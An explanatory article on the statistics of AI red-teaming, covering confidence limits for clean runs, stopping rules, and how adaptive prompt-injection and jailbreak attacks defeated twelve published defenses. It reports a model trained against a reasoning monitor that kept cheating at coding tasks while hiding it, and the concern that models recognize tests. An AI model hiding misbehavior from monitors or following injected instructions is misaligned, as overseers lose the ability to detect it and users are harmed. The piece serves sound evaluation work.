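### What zero successes can rule out

The simplest case is a fixed test of $n$ independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of success. The chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

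$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failed attempts, the limit is about 3%. After 520, the number of prompts in the popular AdvBench test, it is 0.57%. A service that received 10,000 comparable attacks a day could still give harmful answers to as many as 57 of them.

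In practice, attempts are often related, because many test sets contain variations on a few templates and a model that resists one variation will probably resist the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) roughly corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the upper limit rises to about 2%.

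Testers also need to say what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most real queries are not attacks, so this comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

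### How far a clean result should shift a belief

Developers often want to know whether training has reduced the harm rate, for example from $p_1$ to a lower rate $p_0$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean run would be under each rate:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run at the higher of two harm rates divided by its probability at the lower rate. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero strongly favors the lower rate. For 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A developer who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, down from 50%. The same clean run is much more informative about common harms. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%.

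Kaur calculated how many independent prompts a clean run needs to support claims of different strengths. The last two rows compare each harm rate with half that rate.

| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
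| The odds of this rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the developer considers the two rates equally likely before the test. The odds that the model is unsafe then have to fall a hundredfold to justify release.

Some harms are too rare for this approach. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 0.0014%. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Counting borderline answers as harmful would give testers more events to measure, but they would have to assume that borderline answers predict serious ones.

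A single successful attack can be weaker evidence than it looks. One harmful answer in 520 attempts slightly favors a rate of 0.1% over 0.05%, but it also favors 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five harmful answers. A rule that blocks release after any success is therefore stricter than these comparisons require. It can still make sense for the gravest harms, since one reproducible success proves that the model can give the dangerous answer, a possibility that clean runs can never rule out.

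Checking whether one model is safer than another takes even more data. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it about 23% of the time.

### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials. If a campaign succeeds with probability $q_1$ against an unsafe model and $q_0$ against an acceptably safe one, the likelihood ratio after $n$ unsuccessful campaigns is

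$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n .$$

The table uses illustrative rates from Kaur, not measurements of real attacks.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |

All four rows have the same success rate against unsafe models, but one failed campaign in the first row is stronger evidence of safety than five in the third. If an attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe. Testing with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the single campaign in the first row, assuming harm rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones.

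Testers can estimate $q_1$ by running the attack on a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. In adversarial training, the defender's original version is a convenient choice, but it may make the attack look too informative because a weakness that survives training can be harder to find than those in the original. The same problem arises if the defender detects the test and behaves better than usual. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable positive controls but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

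A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, the attempts are not independent and the upper limit of $3/100$ does not apply. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. After ten such campaigns without a success, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 26%.

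### How choosing when to stop spoils the test

These calculations assume that the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance. Suppose instead that they stop after 20 unsuccessful attacks in a row. If 5% of attacks succeed, the chance that the first 20 all fail is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

If testers restart the count after each successful attack and stop only when 20 attacks in a row have failed, the model will always pass eventually. A model that gives in to one attack in 20 will pass after about 36 attempts on average. Even a model that gives in to one in five will pass after about 430, which is a small number for an automated attacker.

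If the testers report only the last 20 attempts, readers will see a clean run. Reporting every attempt would reveal most of the problem, because the record would include the earlier successful attacks.

Retesting after each patch also makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass. Suppose developers require 59 attack attempts without a success. A model with a 5% attack success rate passes this test slightly less than 5% of the time. If the patches do nothing and developers run a new test after each one, the model has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tests. For the same reason, the best validation score among many checkpoints overestimates that checkpoint's true performance.

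Testers can stop early when they only want to prove that a weakness exists, because a successful attack proves it regardless of why they stopped. The stopping rule matters when they want to treat finding no successful attacks as evidence of safety, or to estimate how often attacks succeed.

### Rules that allow an early stop

The easiest remedy is a fixed budget, where the testers choose the number of attempts in advance, make all of them and report every success. This wastes effort when the answer is obvious halfway through.

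Planned interim checks save some of that effort. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns research into how models work internally, notes that evaluators often check their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials before deciding whether to continue. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for these repeated checks. If testers commit to the three checks in advance, they can divide the 5% error probability equally among them. If no attacks succeed, the upper limits on the attack success rate are then 4.0%, 0.82% and 0.41%, compared with 3.0%, 0.60% and 0.30% for a single test of each size.

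A confidence sequence lets testers check their results after every attempt. It gives an interval for each number of attempts, with a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true rate, so testers can stop whenever they like, for any reason. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to reduce the number of questions needed to score a model on a benchmark.

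One simple construction, given in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, spreads the total error probability $\delta$ over all possible stopping points:

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2},\qquad b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, and the interval extends $b_n$ on either side of the observed rate. The interval is easy to compute but very conservative. With no successes, it takes about 4,200 attempts to bring the upper limit below 5%.

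Sequences based on betting can be much tighter. Imagine a tester who starts with $1 and bets that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. In one such bet, the tester's money grows by 2.63% after each unsuccessful attack and halves after each successful one. If the true rate is 5%, the average result of a bet is

$$0.95\times1.0263+0.05\times0.5\approx 1,$$

so the tester neither gains nor loses on average. At higher rates, the tester loses. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester plays. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5%. A clean run gets there after 116 attempts, and each successful attack along the way adds about 27 more.

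| Rule for showing that the rate is below 5% | Attempts needed if none succeeds | When testers may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 59 | At the planned end |
| Three planned checks with equal shares of the error | 80 | At any of the checks |
| The betting rule above | 116 | At any time |
| The simple confidence sequence | About 4,200 | At any time |

Testers also need a rule for bad results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that stops as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the acceptable rate, so it can either pass or fail a model. This may take a very long time if the true rate is close to the acceptable rate, so testers will need to cap the length of the test.

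Reaching the cap should not count as a pass. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for programs that improve themselves by proposing edits and testing them. The method includes "undecided" as a third verdict, and if the budget runs out before the evidence is clear, the program keeps its current version.

The same paper addresses repeated rounds of testing, where the error probabilities of all the rounds must add up to no more than the total the developer accepts. If round $k$ gets a share proportional to $1/k^2$, as in the series above, the total never exceeds 5%, however many rounds there are. When the number of attempts in each round is fixed in advance, showing that the success rate is below 5% takes 69 attempts without a success in the first round and 158 in the tenth. Retesting after every patch is therefore practical, as long as each new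 test requires more attempts without a success than the last.

Wang and colleagues tested their methods on recordings of six loops in which a model rewrote its own instructions. The most efficient method reached the right verdict in every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. But the tasks in those loops were fixed, while a red team faces opponents who invent new attacks, and no stopping rule can correct for attacks the testers never tried.

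### Twelve defenses that had passed their tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how large that gap can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter suspicious text. Two hide a secret test that an injected instruction is likely to disturb.

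The researchers chose an attack to suit each defense. One method trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. Another used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts based on the defended system's responses and a second model's scores, with up to 800 queries per scenario. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, which had looked strong under GCG in other tests, failed on every request.

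The table shows how often prompt injections worked against two models with and without some of the defenses. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive figures count the scenarios in which the rewriting attack succeeded within 800 queries.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
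| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in all 80 scenarios, even without a defense. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack's success rate just below 4%. That limit may well be right for the fixed template, but it didn't apply to an attacker who could change the wording.

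The adaptive attack could learn from its failures and make many more attempts, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. But the attack often succeeded without the larger budget. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. Even a test budget of 100 adaptive queries per scenario would have exposed most of these weaknesses.

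The automated search's progress usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, but a contest with more than 500 human participants showed that this is not a good reason to stop. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Nasr and colleagues think several independent searches would do better than one long one, because results varied a lot between runs.

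Even in the contest, only 0.4% of submissions worked on one challenge, which combined GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 straight failures would have passed the system 92% of the time.

Some defenses are still useful despite these results. PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini both made attacks harder, and filters can block unsophisticated attackers. The researchers tested each defense separately and warn against ranking the defenses by these figures. They also distinguish training on a fixed collection of attacks, which failed here, from training that searches for new attacks as the defender learns. The second kind has produced real robustness, though only against the types of attack used in training.

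### Retraining until the test passes

If a model fails its final test, developers usually change something and try again, and how they use the failed test makes a large difference. Matt MacDermott illustrated this in a 2025 essay with an example about alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match what its developers intended. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes the argument.

Suppose that only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. In 1,000 independent training runs, the outcomes would be:

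| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

If the developers discard each model that fails and train a new one with another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. They would need between five and six runs on average.

Now suppose they train the model to pass the test. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model that fails is almost identical to one that passes, so a small change is enough to make it pass. Training will tend to make that change and leave the model's goals as they were. Nearly every model then passes, and the share that is aligned stays near 10%. The 10% figure depends on this assumption about what training changes, whereas the 50% figure follows from the numbers in the example.

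Even with the better strategy, the risk that a passing model is misaligned is higher than the test's 10% error rate, because misaligned models are so common. If only 1% of training ideas worked, a model that passed would have about an 8% chance of being aligned.

The example also assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, successive models share data, methods and designers, so whatever made one model fail may also affect the next. Repeated failures should make developers less confident in whichever model finally passes. If developers study each failure to decide what to change, they are partly training against the test, though more slowly. Similarly, once they patch the attacks a red team found, they need different attacks to check whether the patch fixed the underlying weakness.

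There is a good argument for training on some tests anyway. Ordinary safety training, including RLHF, already relies on imperfect measures of good behavior, and it can make aligned models more common. Suppose that training on MacDermott's test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made every model pass. A released model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the test were kept in reserve. If the share rose only to 30%, keeping the test in reserve would be better. The choice depends on whether training improves the models more than it weakens the test.

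*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation, preferably ones that make different mistakes. For example, developers could train against a fixed detector, then build a new one for the final evaluation. The new detector is less likely to share the flaws the model has learned to exploit.

Experiments have found both outcomes. The same essay describes OpenAI's work training a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped revealing it in that reasoning. In other experiments, training against a lie detector made models more honest if the detector caught most lies or if the model stayed close to an honest original. Using several monitors that examine different parts of a model's work also seems to make it harder for the model to hide bad behavior. But the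 reasoning becomes less informative when the model can earn a reward only through behavior that the monitor punishes.

The researchers in these experiments knew which behavior to look for and could check whether it was still there. Developers of a new model may not know what to look for, so they need to confirm a falling detection rate with a measure that was not used in training.

### What developers publish about their own limits

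Frontier developers have begun to report how robustness changes with the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which attackers can adapt over several turns. Given a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and also used a held-out attacker to write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests.

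For prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads, OpenAI reports the defender's average success rate per query, which rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but if queries were independent, an attacker who made about 330 of them would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt-injection tests, including one based on connected apps, because recent models score too well on them for the results to be useful.

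According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a prompt injection against the model in a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, 25 would have been enough to reach 99%. Evidently, either some targets were much harder than others or repeated attempts tended to fail for the same reason. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, which would put the upper limit on the success rate per attempt at 1.5% if they were independent.

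Developers can release a model without a clean red-team result. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released Astra despite the remaining failures and relies on classifiers and monitoring outside the model to catch misuse. The system card's discussion of jailbreaks compares Astra with earlier models but sets no minimum score. OpenAI has a firmer rule at an earlier stage, when a model must go through an alignment evaluation that can block its use inside the company.

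Anthropic varies safeguards and access instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November and, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), invited organizations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for access to Mythos.

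Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to assess the risk that a model is itself misaligned. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on the company's alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an analysis of how the current models were trained. The report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes among its limitations. Combining evidence fits Kaur's advice for rare harms, but it also makes the stopping point harder for outsiders to check, because no single result determines it.

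Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers only the technique the developers set out to block. To look for other attacks, Anthropic tests its agents with outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses.

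Outsiders often lack the figures to judge a clean result. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents and found only one result that included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents included enough information to tell how independent the trials were. Developers already have these numbers when they decide to release a model, so publishing them along with the stopping rule would take little extra work.
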